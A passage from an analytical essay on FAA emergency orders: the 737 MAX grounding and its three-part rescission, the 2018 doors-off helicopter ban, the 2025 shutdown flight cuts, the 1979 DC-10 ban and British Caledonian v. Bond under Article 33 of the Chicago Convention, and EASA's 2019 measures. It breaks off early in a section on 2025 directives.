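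The November directive was a stronger reason to act early than the unfinished calculation. The FAA had let the MAX keep flying because it assumed that pilots who knew the checklist could handle a bad sensor. On March 10 nobody could rule out that MCAS had caused the second crash as well. If it had, that assumption was wrong, and the safety of every MAX still flying depended on it.

### The order, part by part

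Elwell signed the order on March 13. The FAA published it under part 91 of its regulations, which contains the general rules for operating aircraft, instead of part 39, where airworthiness directives appear. Part 91 fits the order's content, since the order prohibits flights and requires no work on any airplane.

The emergency order contains two prohibitions that partly overlap. The first bars "U.S. certificated operators", chiefly airlines, from operating the MAX anywhere in the world, so American Airlines, Southwest and United could not fly theirs at all. The second bars everyone from operating a MAX in US territory, whatever its country of registration, so Air Canada could not fly one into Florida. Neither prohibition applied to a foreign airline flying a MAX outside the United States or, on a plain reading, to a private American owner who had no operating certificate and was flying abroad.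 That second gap was small, but it may have applied to Fertitta Enterprises, which was on the FAA's list of 59 MAX operators and is not an airline.

The order took effect immediately, while some MAXs were in the air. Those airplanes could continue to their "soonest planned landing" instead of diverting to the nearest airport, but they could not take off again. The FAA did not explain why it allowed this, but both crashed airplanes had gone down within minutes of takeoff, and suddenly diverting many flights would have added risks.

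The order made exceptions for flights without passengers. The FAA could issue special flight permits for operators to move airplanes to storage or a repair base, and for operators or Boeing to carry out production tests, repairs and maintenance. It could also issue *experimental airworthiness certificates*, which allow an airplane to fly for purposes such as testing a new design. Boeing needed these certificates to show that a fix worked, because parts of the FAA's review depended on flight tests, so a complete ban on flying the MAX would have been hard to end.

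Elwell based the order on three numbered findings. Two describe the crashes. The third describes the 737-8 and 737-9 as nearly identical in design, which matters because both crashed airplanes were 737-8s and the order also grounded the 737-9. The order contains no finding of a defect or an unsafe design, and it does not mention MCAS or the November directive.

The determination that an emergency existed follows the findings and is worded very cautiously. The new evidence indicated "some similarities" between the accidents, which called for further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause". This low threshold matches the statute. Officials actually used a higher one, and the agency had spent three days looking for a firmer link, but the order mentions neither fact. A future Administrator could cite the 2019 order as a precedent for grounding a type because of a possible shared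 cause.

The order had no end date and listed no repair or other conditions for lifting it. It was to last until the FAA rescinded or changed it, which the Administrator would do on determining that the prohibitions were "no longer necessary" to address an emergency. A single airline could do nothing to get its own fleet back into passenger service, whereas the 787 directive, though almost as vague, let an operator submit a method and ask a named manager to approve it.

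The remaining paragraphs deal mainly with penalties for prohibited flights and the right to ask a court for review.

### Twenty months on the ground

A week after the order, the FAA told foreign authorities that Boeing was developing new flight control software and that reviewing it was a priority. The order stayed in force for 616 days, about six times as long as the 787 ban, even though Boeing had been working on the software since before the second crash.

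One reason is that the work expanded beyond Boeing's first changes, which concerned only the conditions under which MCAS activated and reset. As testing continued, the FAA began to examine how MCAS worked within the larger system that trims the airplane. In the final design, MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and will not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes high, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column.

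The review also found faults that accident investigators had not identified. A very unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could have caused a command that moved the stabilizer the wrong way, and the pilots would have had to react quickly. Boeing added a monitor that lets the computers detect and stop such a command. Some of the stabilizer's wiring did not meet FAA rules on separation, so Boeing had to separate or reroute it. The cockpit alert for a disagreement between the two sensors worked only on airplanes with an optional display, and Boeing made it work on all of them.

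The FAA also stopped relying on crews to use a checklist quickly, which had been the whole remedy in its November 2018 directive. It now required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

By its own count, the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the work, compared with Gilligan's estimate of 7,000 for the 787. More than 40 of its engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on it full time. The agency made every finding of compliance itself, rather than delegating any to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. It also set up a board to check Boeing's solution, made up of experts from the Air Force, NASA and other bodies who had not helped certify the MAX. Aviation authorities from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined the FAA in trials of the new procedures and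 pilot training. The trials ended at London's Gatwick Airport on September 22, 2020.

Meanwhile, on August 6, 2020, the FAA proposed an airworthiness directive to require the fix on US-registered MAXs and invited comments. It approved the amended type design on November 17 and issued the final rule, directive 2020-24-02, the next day. The directive required operators to bring each airplane into line with the amended design before further flight. They had to install the new software, update the flight manual, and test both angle-of-attack sensors.

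With the 787, the FAA had skipped prior public comment both when it imposed the ban and when it required the repair. For the MAX, it could follow the ordinary procedure and take comments first, because the emergency order was already keeping passengers off the airplane. Taking comments probably didn't lengthen the grounding much, since the pilot trials ran until late September and the design wasn't approved until November.

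### The three-part rescission

On November 18 the FAA also rescinded the emergency order. It could not simply replace the order with the directive, because the two covered different airplanes. The order applied to any MAX that a US airline operated and any MAX in US territory. The directive applied only to MAXs on the US register that the FAA had already certificated. In its rescission, the FAA therefore divided the airplanes into three groups:

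| Airplanes | When the order ended for them | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US-registered MAXs | When the FAA published directive 2020-24-02 | The directive, which kept each airplane on the ground until its operator had finished the work |
| MAXs that had yet to receive an FAA airworthiness certificate or export certificate | November 18, 2020 | The amended type design, which each airplane had to match to get its certificate |
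| Foreign-registered MAXs in US airspace | November 18, 2020 | The home country's requirements, backed by the FAA's use of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, to restrict entry |

The FAA tied the end of the order for US airplanes to the directive's publication, so there was no interval in which an airline could lawfully fly an unmodified MAX. From then on, the ban applied to each airplane individually, as it had under the second 787 directive, and an airline could end the ban on its own airplanes by doing the required work.

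New airplanes did not need a directive, because Boeing had to build them to the amended design before the FAA would certify them. The agency had left future 787s out of its April 2013 directive for much the same reason.

After November 18, the rules were loosest for foreign airplanes. The order had barred them from US territory, but now the FAA would restrict a foreign MAX only if its home authority required neither the amended design nor an alternative at least as safe.

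Before airlines could fly passengers on the MAX again, they still had to carry out maintenance, and their pilots had to complete special training, which the FAA had set out in a separate report on the same day.

### Did the FAA begin a proceeding "immediately"?

Section 46105(c) required the FAA to immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The agency proposed its directive 512 days after the order, on August 6, 2020.

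In the rescission, the FAA restated this duty and described how it had met it. It said it had determined that the two accidents had a common cause, identified an unsafe condition likely to exist in other MAXs, and "began proceedings to address the unsafe condition". The next event it described was the August proposal. It did not say when the proceedings began or whether the proposal was their first step.

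If the proceeding was the rulemaking, it did not begin immediately in any ordinary sense. The FAA has a stronger argument that "proceeding" covers its whole response, since the statute does not specify a kind of proceeding and the agency started work at once. It was already reviewing Boeing's software when it signed the order. It met with the three US airlines that had MAXs and with their pilots' unions on April 12, 2019, and by the middle of May it had asked for public comment on a draft report about pilot training. It also had a practical excuse for the late proposal, because a directive that requires a repair has to describe it, and in 2019 Boeing and the FAA were still working out what the repair should be.

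The FAA did not need a finished repair to open a proceeding, which weakens that excuse. It had invited comments on the first 787 directive when no approved repair existed. In 2019 it could have asked for comments on whether the grounding was justified, how far it should reach and what conditions should end it. A technical review between a regulator and a manufacturer gives no one else a chance to argue those points. The consultation on pilot training came closer, but it covered how to return the MAX to service, not whether the ban was justified.

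The FAA applied the other half of the duty, to give the proceeding preference when practicable, more oddly. It wrote in the rescission that it was "now practicable" to give preference to the proceedings it had begun, but it issued the rule that completed them the same day. It seems to have meant that the directive could now take precedence over the emergency order. Under the fuller wording of 1958, however, preference meant that the agency should deal with such proceedings before its other business, which is useful when a proceeding starts but makes very little difference when it is ending.

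On balance, the FAA met its duty to start a proceeding only if its technical work with Boeing counts as one. The statute sets no penalty for a late start and does not make the order lapse because of one. Anyone challenging the order in a court of appeals had 60 days to file, a period that ended in May 2019, almost 15 months before the FAA proposed its directive.

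## The 2018 emergency order on helicopter flights with open doors

A year before the 737 MAX order, the FAA used section 46105(c) to stop a practice rather than ground an aircraft type. Companies were flying paying passengers with the doors open or removed, and some put them in harnesses they could not get out of quickly. Five people drowned in such harnesses on March 11, 2018, and the FAA issued its order eleven days later.

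### The East River crash

Liberty Helicopters operated the flight under a contract with NYONair, which marketed its trips as FlyNYON. The aircraft was an Airbus AS350 B2 with three doors removed and the fourth locked open, so passengers could photograph New York with their legs hanging outside. To keep them from falling, NYONair gave each one a full-body harness of the kind people wear to work at heights. A tether ran from the back of the harness to an anchor point in the cabin, with a locking carabiner (a metal clip that has to be unscrewed to open) at each end.

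After a normal flight, staff unscrewed the clip behind each passenger's back. In an emergency, passengers had to reach the clip themselves or cut the harness with a tool they carried in a pouch. They had watched a safety video about this, but it showed a person opening somebody else's clip, according to the FAA's *Use of Supplemental Restraint Systems* (2023).

The same equipment also brought the helicopter down, according to the NTSB's *Inadvertent Activation of the Fuel Shutoff Lever and Subsequent Ditching* (2019). The front passenger leaned back several times to take pictures, and the loose end of the tether, which hung near the controls on the floor, caught the fuel shutoff lever. The engine lost power at 1,900 feet. The pilot landed on the river, but the emergency floats did not fully inflate, and the helicopter was upside down and submerged about 11 seconds after touching the water.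 The pilot, who wore only an ordinary FAA-approved restraint, released it under water and escaped, but none of the passengers got free.

On March 19 the NTSB urged the FAA to ban commercial open-door flights that used passenger harnesses unless passengers could release themselves quickly without cutting anything. The FAA issued the emergency order three days later.

### What the order prohibited, and for whom

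Daniel Elwell, who later signed the 737 MAX order, also signed this one. The FAA's *"Doors-off" and "Open-door" Flight Prohibition* (2018) contains two bans, both limited to flights "for compensation or hire" with the doors open or removed. The first forbids the use of "supplemental passenger restraint systems" unless the FAA has determined that a passenger can release them quickly. The second forbids carrying passengers unless FAA-approved seat belts or harnesses secure them at all times. Without the second ban, an operator could have complied by removing the harnesses and letting passengers sit in the doorway unrestrained.

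The order defines a supplemental restraint as one "not installed on the aircraft pursuant to an FAA approval". It names no manufacturer or model, so a company could not avoid the ban by switching to a different brand of climbing gear.

The order bound anyone, including individual pilots, who conducted such flights in the United States or in a US-registered aircraft anywhere. (The 737 MAX order applied to US airlines abroad, whatever the airplane's registration.) FAA regulations define "operate" to include causing or authorizing an aircraft's use, even without legal control of it, so the order arguably covered a company like NYONair as well as one like Liberty. A pilot who violated the order risked a penalty of up to $1,437 per flight or the loss of a license, and a larger company risked a penalty of up to $32,666 per flight.

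In the order, the FAA found that the harnesses "may have prevented" a quick escape, and reasoned that passengers could face the same hazard in other emergencies, such as a fire on the ground. It declared an emergency because of the threat from unapproved restraints in general. It did not find that the AS350 or any other aircraft had a defect, and it did not mention the fuel lever.

Read literally, the order seems to have banned paid skydiving, since skydivers also fly with the door open and cannot stay strapped in. The FAA told its inspectors in a notice dated April 10, *Emergency Order of Prohibition Pertaining to "Doors-Off" Flight Operations* (2018), that the order did not apply to parachuting, to helicopters carrying external loads or to government flights. These exclusions were sensible, but the order itself contains none of them. An agency that writes a ban in eleven days will probably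 restrict some people it did not intend to.

### How operators could resume

An operator could keep flying with the doors off as long as everyone stayed in a seat belt. To use harnesses again, it had to show "clearly and convincingly" that a passenger could get out of one quickly without a knife or other tool, without help, and with no training beyond a preflight briefing.

The FAA first sent applications to its helicopter engineers in Fort Worth, but within three weeks it had moved the work to the Flight Standards Service, which oversees aircraft operations. Applicants had to fill in a form, list the make and model of each component and the safety standard it met, supply the text of the briefing, and post a YouTube video, no more than eight seconds long, of someone getting out of the harness. If satisfied, the FAA issued a *letter of authorization*, which an operator had to carry on the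 aircraft. Photographers and others who brought their own harnesses could get personal letters.

By October 15, 2019, the FAA had issued 41 letters to operators and 13 to individuals. The helicopter magazine Vertical reported that FlyNYON got one a few months after the crash and resumed selling doors-off photo flights.

This process let businesses reopen fairly quickly, but the test was weak. FAA staff judged each harness from documents and a video, and the agency saw no need to examine the harness itself. An eight-second video of somebody who knows the harness releasing it in good conditions is poor evidence that a first-time passenger could do so while hanging upside down in cold water. In December 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general made five recommendations for improving the process and the FAA's oversight (DOT OIG, 2020). The FAA accepted four and part of the fifth.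 According to Vertical (2020), the audit concluded that more than two and a half years after the crash, the agency still had no effective way to ensure that operators used these harnesses safely.

### Why a directive would have fitted badly

To issue an airworthiness directive, the FAA must find an unsafe condition in a product and expect it in other products of the same type design. The harness was workplace safety gear, and the tether was webbing from a climbing supplier. Neither was part of the approved design of the AS350 or any other aircraft. An AS350 with its doors shut and its passengers in seat belts did not have the problem. A directive on the AS350 would have burdened owners who never flew with open doors and harnesses, and it would have missed everyone who used harnesses in other aircraft. The FAA later learned from the applications that people were also using the harnesses in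 airplanes.

Part 39 also covers appliances, so the FAA might have tried to treat the harness as the product. But NYONair had assembled its system from gear made for other purposes, so there was no type design to fault and no registry of owners to notify. A directive against that combination would also have left operators free to buy another harness that was just as hard to release.

When the FAA wrote a permanent rule, it considered requiring design approval for harnesses and decided against it. The agency reasoned that a harness only has to stop people from falling out in flight, because seat belts protect them during takeoff and landing. The FAA must approve the anchor point on the aircraft, but not the harness itself.

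The helicopter's design was partly to blame, however. The NTSB (2024) found that the certification requirements for the fuel shutoff lever did not include protection against this kind of accidental activation. A directive could, in principle, have addressed the cause of the engine stoppage by requiring a guard over the lever on every AS350, whereas the order addressed the passengers' inability to get out.

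The order did not address the lever. It did not even forbid passengers in harnesses to sit beside the pilot, where the tether had caught. The FAA did not prohibit this until October 2024, nearly five years after the NTSB had determined the cause of the crash.

### Six and a half years of a temporary order

In the 2018 order, the FAA wrote that it "intends to initiate a rulemaking" while the order remained in effect. This promise was firmer than the one in its later 737 MAX order, but the FAA took much longer to keep it.

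| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 22, 2018 | The FAA issues the emergency order |
| July 8, 2019 | It replaces a series of one-year notices to inspectors with standing guidance |
| December 8, 2020 | The inspector general publishes the audit, which recommends a rulemaking |
| November 21, 2023 | The FAA proposes a new section of its regulations, 14 CFR 91.108 |
| August 22, 2024 | It publishes the final rule |
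| October 21, 2024 | Section 91.108 takes effect |
| July 21, 2025 | The FAA cancels the guidance |

The proposal came 2,070 days after the order, about four times as long as the FAA took to propose its 737 MAX directive. The agency could explain the MAX delay by the lack of a repair to propose, but for open-door flights it had a workable standard from the first day, because the order's release criteria are close to those in the final rule. There was probably little urgency, because a tour company with a letter of authorization could keep operating, while airlines with grounded fleets lose money every day.

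The delay left known gaps in place. The order did not cover unpaid flights, flights with the doors closed, or crew members in harnesses. It also did not require harnesses to resist opening by accident, or prohibit holding a small child on one's lap beside an open door. Section 91.108 covers all of these. It also sets a minimum age of 15 for using a harness, bars anyone in a harness from the cockpit, and requires passengers to demonstrate before the flight that they can release themselves. Operators no longer need a letter from the FAA; the pilot in command decides whether a harness meets the requirements.

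The public had no formal proposal to comment on for more than five years, and the 60 days for challenging the order in court had run out in May 2018. When the FAA finally asked for comments, it received ten, nine of them supportive. Probably not many people had objected to the order in the meantime, but a more controversial one could have lasted just as long.

Because the FAA considered the order "temporary," it also measured the final rule's costs and benefits against conditions before 2018 (Federal Register, 2024). Discounted at 7 percent a year, the rule would cost $22.3 million over 20 years and bring $26.8 million to $40.2 million in benefits, mainly by averting two crashes like the one in the East River. But the order was already supposed to keep passengers from drowning in their harnesses. Measured against the order, the rule would cost $11.8 million, and the FAA could not put a figure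 on the extra safety from passenger demonstrations, the main added expense. The rule did add some benefit, since the order had left the cockpit gap open, but the comparison with conditions before 2018 overstates how much.

The order also shaped the permanent rule by giving the FAA a reason not to ban harness flights altogether. When one commenter asked for a complete ban, the agency replied that this would be arbitrary, because it had already determined under the emergency order that some of these flights could be safe. The FAA had first made that judgment six years earlier, in eleven days and without public comment.

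It is unclear whether the order has formally ended. Under its terms, the Administrator "will issue a rescission order" once a regulation supersedes it. The FAA notes in its record for the standing guidance, *Emergency Order of Prohibition Pertaining to "Doors-Off" Flight Operations* (2019), that section 91.108 superseded the guidance. But it does not appear to have published a rescission of the emergency order, as it did for the 737 MAX order. Formally, operators might still need an FAA determination that section 91.108 does not require. A court would very likely hold that the rule had replaced the order, but the FAA could have removed the doubt with a one-page notice.

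### The flight cuts of November 2025

The FAA also relied on section 46105(c) to cut flights at busy airports during the 2025 government shutdown. This was another order about conduct, and it lasted ten days.

The original plan called for cutting flights by 4 percent at first, then 6 percent on November 11, 8 percent on November 13, and finally 10 percent. Airlines chose which flights to drop and sent daily lists to the FAA, which could reject them if, for example, the cuts fell too heavily on regional routes. A large carrier risked a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit. The order also allowed cuts of up to 10 percent in private flying at these airports, and let short-staffed control facilities decline some services, such as handling practice approaches.

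Making competing airlines cut flights together had two side effects. Airlines can lose scarce takeoff and landing slots if they do not use them, so the FAA promised to count the canceled flights as flown. Coordinating the cuts could also have exposed the airlines to antitrust claims. The Justice Department said it was not inclined to act against them for complying, but advised them to have antitrust lawyers present whenever they talked to each other.

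The shutdown ended on November 12. That day the FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) held the cut at 6 percent, so the last two steps never took effect. The FAA's *November 14 Addendum* (2025) lowered the cut to 3 percent. On November 16 the FAA (2025) announced that the restrictions would end at 6 a.m. the next day. Its safety team had recommended this after reviewing safety trends and seeing a steady decline in staffing problems at control facilities.

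The FAA's original order said the restrictions would end when funding was restored and there was confidence that the strain on the system had eased. The emergency was also temporary, but harnesses that trap people remain dangerous until operators stop using them, so that hazard needed a permanent rule.

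## Foreign aircraft under the DC-10 ban of 1979 and Europe's measures of 2019

An FAA airworthiness directive binds only aircraft on the US register, so it does not stop a foreign airline from landing the same type of airplane at a US airport. This did not matter in 2013, because foreign airlines and governments grounded the other 787s themselves. The 737 MAX order of 2019 applied to every MAX in US territory, including foreign ones. But a treaty limits what the United States may do to foreign aircraft, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that the FAA had violated it by banning foreign DC-10s.

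### Article 33 of the Chicago Convention

A type certificate approves a design, but each airplane also needs its own *certificate of airworthiness* from the country that registers it. Airlines would find it impractical to get another certificate for each airplane from every country they fly to, so under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, member countries recognize each other's certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the convention's minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which administers the convention, sets those standards in Annex 8.

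The proviso concerns a country's rules, not the condition of an airplane. If Britain certifies its DC-10s under rules that meet Annex 8, then even if American engineers think the DC-10 has a dangerous flaw, the United States has to accept the certificates and leave Britain to deal with the flaw.

### From the Chicago crash to SFAR 40

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed on takeoff from O'Hare airport in Chicago, killing all 271 people on board. The appeals court's opinion in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (Robb, 1981) recounts what happened. The left engine tore away with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, and cut hydraulic and electrical lines. Some of the slats, which help a wing produce lift at low speed, then retracted. The crew slowed down, which is normally the right response to losing an engine. They did not know that the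 damage had raised the speed at which the left wing would stall.

On May 28 the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering inspections of the pylon attachments on US-registered DC-10s. A day later, a second emergency directive required more thorough inspections and grounded the US fleet until operators had done them. By June 2 the NTSB had connected a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended taking the engine off the pylon before removing the pylon from the wing, but some mechanics removed both together with a forklift. Misaligning them by a fraction of an inch during reinstallation could crack the pylon.

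On the evening of June 5 the FAA confirmed cracks that the first inspections had missed in two more American Airlines DC-10s. It initially concluded that maintenance had not caused them, which pointed to a fault in the design. At 2:20 the next morning the Administrator, Langhorne Bond, decided to suspend the DC-10's type certificate. The FAA later reviewed the maintenance reports and concluded that the shortcut had caused these cracks too.

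The suspension stopped only US-registered airplanes. At 6 p.m. on June 6 Bond therefore issued a separate rule, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (SFAR 40, 1979), which barred everyone from landing or taking off in a DC-10 in the United States. A foreign DC-10 already in the country or on its way could leave by the most direct feasible route, without passengers or cargo. The FAA described the rule as a ban on operating the DC-10 in US airspace, but the text does not forbid flying over the country without landing. Suspending the 787's type certificate in 2013, as Goglia wanted the FAA to do, would also have stopped only US-registered airplanes.

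The FAA justified the ban by saying that the DC-10 "might not" meet US certification standards. It did not claim that any foreign government had certified its DC-10s under inadequate rules, and this omission decided the court case.

After the US suspension, several foreign governments provisionally suspended their own DC-10 certificates. European officials and airlines then worked out a special inspection and maintenance program. A review board representing 14 nations and 13 airlines approved it in Zurich on June 18, with three FAA observers present. The next day Britain made the program compulsory and restored its certificates, and other European countries did much the same.

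On June 25 European governments asked the United States to lift its ban for the DC-10s they had cleared. The United States refused because FAA Administrator Bond was waiting for investigations into the DC-10's design and into airline maintenance. On July 13, after receiving the reports, he found that the design met US standards in the respects investigated, restored the type certificate and ended SFAR 40. The rule had lasted 37 days, and for the last 24 British DC-10s had valid certificates but could not land in the United States.

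### British Caledonian v. Bond

British Caledonian sued on June 27. Lufthansa, Swissair and the Swiss charter airline Balair asked the FAA that day to rescind the rule, and sued on July 11 after getting no answer. Alitalia joined later. The British government and Northwest Airlines, an American carrier, filed briefs urging the court to set the rule aside.

The FAA argued that the case was moot because the ban had ended. The court disagreed because five weeks was too short to litigate the question and a similar ban could easily happen again. Judge Robb observed that aviation authorities are often unsure at first why an airplane has crashed. As long as the FAA claimed the power to ignore foreign certificates at such times, foreign airlines could expect it to do so. The airlines also hoped to seek damages, but the court gave no opinion on whether they could recover any.

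On the main question, the court held that Article 33 is *self-executing*, meaning that US courts can apply it without further legislation. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 also required the Administrator to act consistently with US treaty obligations. Under Article 33 and the related bilateral agreements, the United States could question another country's airworthiness judgment only if that country had failed to observe the minimum standards. Bond had never said that any country had failed to do so. At oral argument the government's lawyer conceded this, but said the government had "reserved" the point in case its other arguments failed. The court would not accept a reason that the FAA had not given at the time. It recognized that such an accusation would be diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government wishing to rely on it had to make it anyway.

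The FAA's main defense was Article 9(b) of the convention, which Bond had not cited when he issued the rule. The article lets a country temporarily restrict or prohibit flying over its territory in an emergency or for public safety, as long as it treats aircraft of all foreign nationalities alike. The court read Article 9 as a power to close areas to all aircraft, for example because of danger on the ground. It relied on the article's place in a chapter about flight over territory and on its marginal heading, "Prohibited Areas".

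The FAA's reading was better than the court made it seem. SFAR 40 was temporary, concerned public safety and applied regardless of nationality. The court worried that the FAA's reading would override Article 33, but a short emergency exception would have left Article 33 in force the rest of the time. The court did not address that possibility in its opinion.

But later practice fits the court's reading better. Zhang (2023), in *Protection of aviation security through the establishment of prohibited airspace*, discusses the 96-hour US grounding after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Libya's closure of its airspace in 2011. Both governments stopped air traffic generally rather than singling out an aircraft model. Zhang also argues that Article 9 covers only overflight, while Article 6 governs whether a scheduled airline may fly into a country at all. If so, Article 9 was an especially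 poor defense of SFAR 40, which banned landings and takeoffs and did not mention overflight. But Libya turned flights back by refusing or canceling landing permits, and ICAO treated that as an exercise of Article 9(b), which counts against Zhang's narrower view.

Article 6 requires a scheduled airline to have the permission of the country it flies to. Countries grant that permission in agreements with each other that limit the reasons for withdrawing it, so Article 6 does not necessarily give the FAA an easier way to stop foreign aircraft.

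### The room left for emergency action

The court left the FAA some ways to act against foreign aircraft in an emergency. Under the standard US air transport agreement, either country could suspend an airline's permission to operate if the airline broke certain laws or its home government failed to maintain airworthiness standards. Normally the two governments had to consult first, but either could act at once if this was essential to prevent further violations. The FAA could have banned another country's DC-10s immediately if it had accused that country of failing to maintain airworthiness standards.

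This would be hard to do on the night after a crash. The FAA would need evidence about the certification systems of Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Italy, but it had only evidence about cracked pylons, and a country with good rules can still register an airplane with a hidden flaw.

The FAA also argued that suspending the US type certificate had removed the basis for the foreign certificates, because other countries had relied on it when they certified their own DC-10s. Robb wrote that the court had "no opinion" on whether this argument was valid, because the record did not show such reliance. When Britain restored its certificates, it had treated the US approval as a useful starting point but asked for more evidence on matters such as metal fatigue. The ruling seems to leave the argument open where a country just copies the FAA's approval. But the court added that the agreements leave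 safety questions arising after certification to the country of registry, and that reasoning would apply to a copied approval too.

The court also gave the FAA no grace period, holding that issuing SFAR 40 was itself a violation. It could have held that Bond acted lawfully on June 6 and unlawfully only when he refused to readmit airplanes that Europe had cleared. That ruling would have suited the facts, since several governments had suspended their own certificates in the meantime, leaving the United States fewer to recognize.

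### Europe's two measures of March 12, 2019

Forty years later, Europe barred foreign airlines from using an American airplane that the FAA still considered safe. On March 12, 2019, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and a day before the FAA's order, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued two documents on the 737 MAX, both effective at 19:00 UTC that day.

The first, EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), was an emergency airworthiness directive issued for the European Union and for other European countries that take part in the agency's work. It applied to every 737-8 and 737-9 under European airworthiness rules, and its instruction to operators was "do not operate the aeroplane". The FAA had written its 787 directive as an instruction to make a repair that did not exist, but EASA's directive shows that a product rule can impose a ban directly.

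The directive allowed one flight, with up to two stops and without commercial passengers or cargo, to take an airplane to a place where mechanics could fix it. On March 25, EASA revised this exception to allow other flights without passengers if the operator had a permit and EASA approved the conditions.

The second document, EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), was a *safety directive* addressed to "third country operators", meaning airlines from outside the European system that hold an EASA authorization to fly there. It barred them from making commercial flights with the MAX into, within or out of EU territory. It did not cover non-commercial flights, so a private owner could apparently still have flown a MAX registered outside Europe into the EU.

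EASA combined a rule about the airplane with a command to foreign airlines, using a different legal power for each. It called the measures precautionary and gave the same reason in both documents, that similar causes "cannot be excluded" for the two crashes. The FAA waited another day for evidence that pointed to a possible link.

Neither document mentions Article 33 or accuses a foreign government of falling below the minimum standards. By the reasoning of the 1981 decision, the safety directive was unlawful, because EASA framed it as a limit on what authorized airlines could do when the only reason for the limit was doubt about the airplane. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* said that the airspace bans several countries imposed that month also appeared to contradict Article 33. A US court's reading of the convention does not bind EASA, but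 European governments had taken the same view of Article 33 in 1979, when the DC-10 ban shut out their own airlines.

Britain, then still in the EU, had acted six hours before EASA and put both bans in one document. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Directive SD-2019/001* (2019) barred British-registered MAXs from flying anywhere and also covered MAXs registered outside Europe. The authority wrote that it needed assurance that the airplanes were "fully compliant with internationally recognised standards". That is closer to the test in Article 33, although wanting assurance is weaker than finding that another country has failed to meet the standards.

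The ban on foreign airlines also outlasted the FAA's order. Six days after the FAA rescinded the order, EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2020) proposed new terms for their return. The ban remained in force until EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) replaced it on January 27, 2021, 70 days after the FAA rescinded its order. During those 70 days, a US airline that had made every repair the FAA required still could not use the airplane for commercial flights to the EU. British Caledonian had been in the same position for 24 days in 1979.

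| | SFAR 40 | EASA's safety directive | FAA order of 2019, as applied to foreign aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights barred | Landings and takeoffs in the United States | Commercial flights into, within or out of the EU | All operation in US territory |
| Main exceptions | Departures without passengers or cargo | Non-commercial flights | Completing a flight in progress; flights that the FAA specially permitted |
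| Stated concern | The design might not meet US standards | Similar causes could not be excluded | Similarities suggested a possible shared cause |
| Time in force | 37 days | 687 days | 616 days |

### Would the 1981 ruling have threatened the 737 MAX order?

The ruling would have threatened the part of the FAA's order that covered foreign-registered airplanes. Like SFAR 40, the order contained no finding that any foreign government had fallen below the minimum standards, and it did not mention the Chicago Convention. The FAA had not suspended the MAX's type certificate either, so it could not have used the argument the court left undecided.

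The FAA might have argued that it was regulating flights, not rejecting anyone's certificate. But SFAR 40 was also written as an exception to the FAA's operating rules, and the court looked at why the FAA had banned the flights. The 2019 order went further than SFAR 40 in one respect, because a ban on all operation in US territory seems to include overflight.

Section 46105(c) would have given the FAA a newer argument, because its phrase "without regard to this part", read literally, would also set aside the duty to respect treaties, now in 49 U.S.C. § 40105. The 1958 wording and the 1981 opinion both support a narrower reading that would leave that duty in place. Robb noted that SFAR 40 had taken effect without notice under the older version of this emergency power, and the court still held the Administrator to the treaty. But the FAA had not cited that power as authority for the rule, so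 the court did not have to decide whether the power could override a treaty.

A successful challenge under Article 33 would probably have left most of the order standing. The article protects foreign certificates, so it would not have helped American, Southwest or United. Courts can set aside part of an FAA order, so a court could have removed the ban on foreign-registered airplanes and kept the rest. EASA made that separation clearer by issuing two documents, but the FAA could get much the same protection with one.

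Foreign airlines had little reason to sue over the FAA's grounding of the MAX. By March 13, 2019, most major regulators had grounded it, so a win in an American court would not have let those airlines fly it. In 1979 the conflict became serious only after European governments had cleared their DC-10s and the FAA still refused to admit them. The FAA lifted its MAX ban before EASA did.

If a foreign regulator had cleared the MAX in early 2020, its country's airlines would have missed the 60-day deadline for challenging the FAA's order. They could still have asked the FAA to lift the ban and gone to court if it did not, as Lufthansa did. Under the review provision quoted in the order, an airline based abroad would probably have had to file in the D.C. Circuit, which decided the 1981 case. Even with that favorable precedent, a quick decision would not have been guaranteed, since British Caledonian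 won about two years after its airplanes had been allowed back.

When the FAA rescinded the order in 2020, it did cite Article 33, along with Annex 8, as the basis for restricting any foreign MAX whose home authority did not require a fix as safe as Boeing's. This is closer to what the court had asked for, since it depends on what the foreign authority requires. But Article 33 requires only that a country meet ICAO's minimum standards, while the FAA required a fix as safe as the design it had approved. The FAA would therefore have restricted MAXs from a country whose rules met the ICAO minimum but did not require such a fix, and that country's airlines would have had a good case under the 1981 ruling.

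## The MD-11 and Airbus A320 directives of November 2025

In November 2025 the FAA used emergency directives to stop two types of jet, twenty days apart. The MD-11, an aging freighter, stayed on the ground for six months because no approved repair existed. About 6,000 jets in the Airbus A320 family, some of the most common airliners in the world, also needed work. Airlines finished nearly all of it within three days, mostly by going back to an older software version. The FAA gave both groups of operators much the same instruction, to deal with the fault before flying again.

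### Another ban with no repair to offer

On November 4, a UPS MD-11 lost its left engine and the pylon that held it while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, according to the Associated Press (2026).

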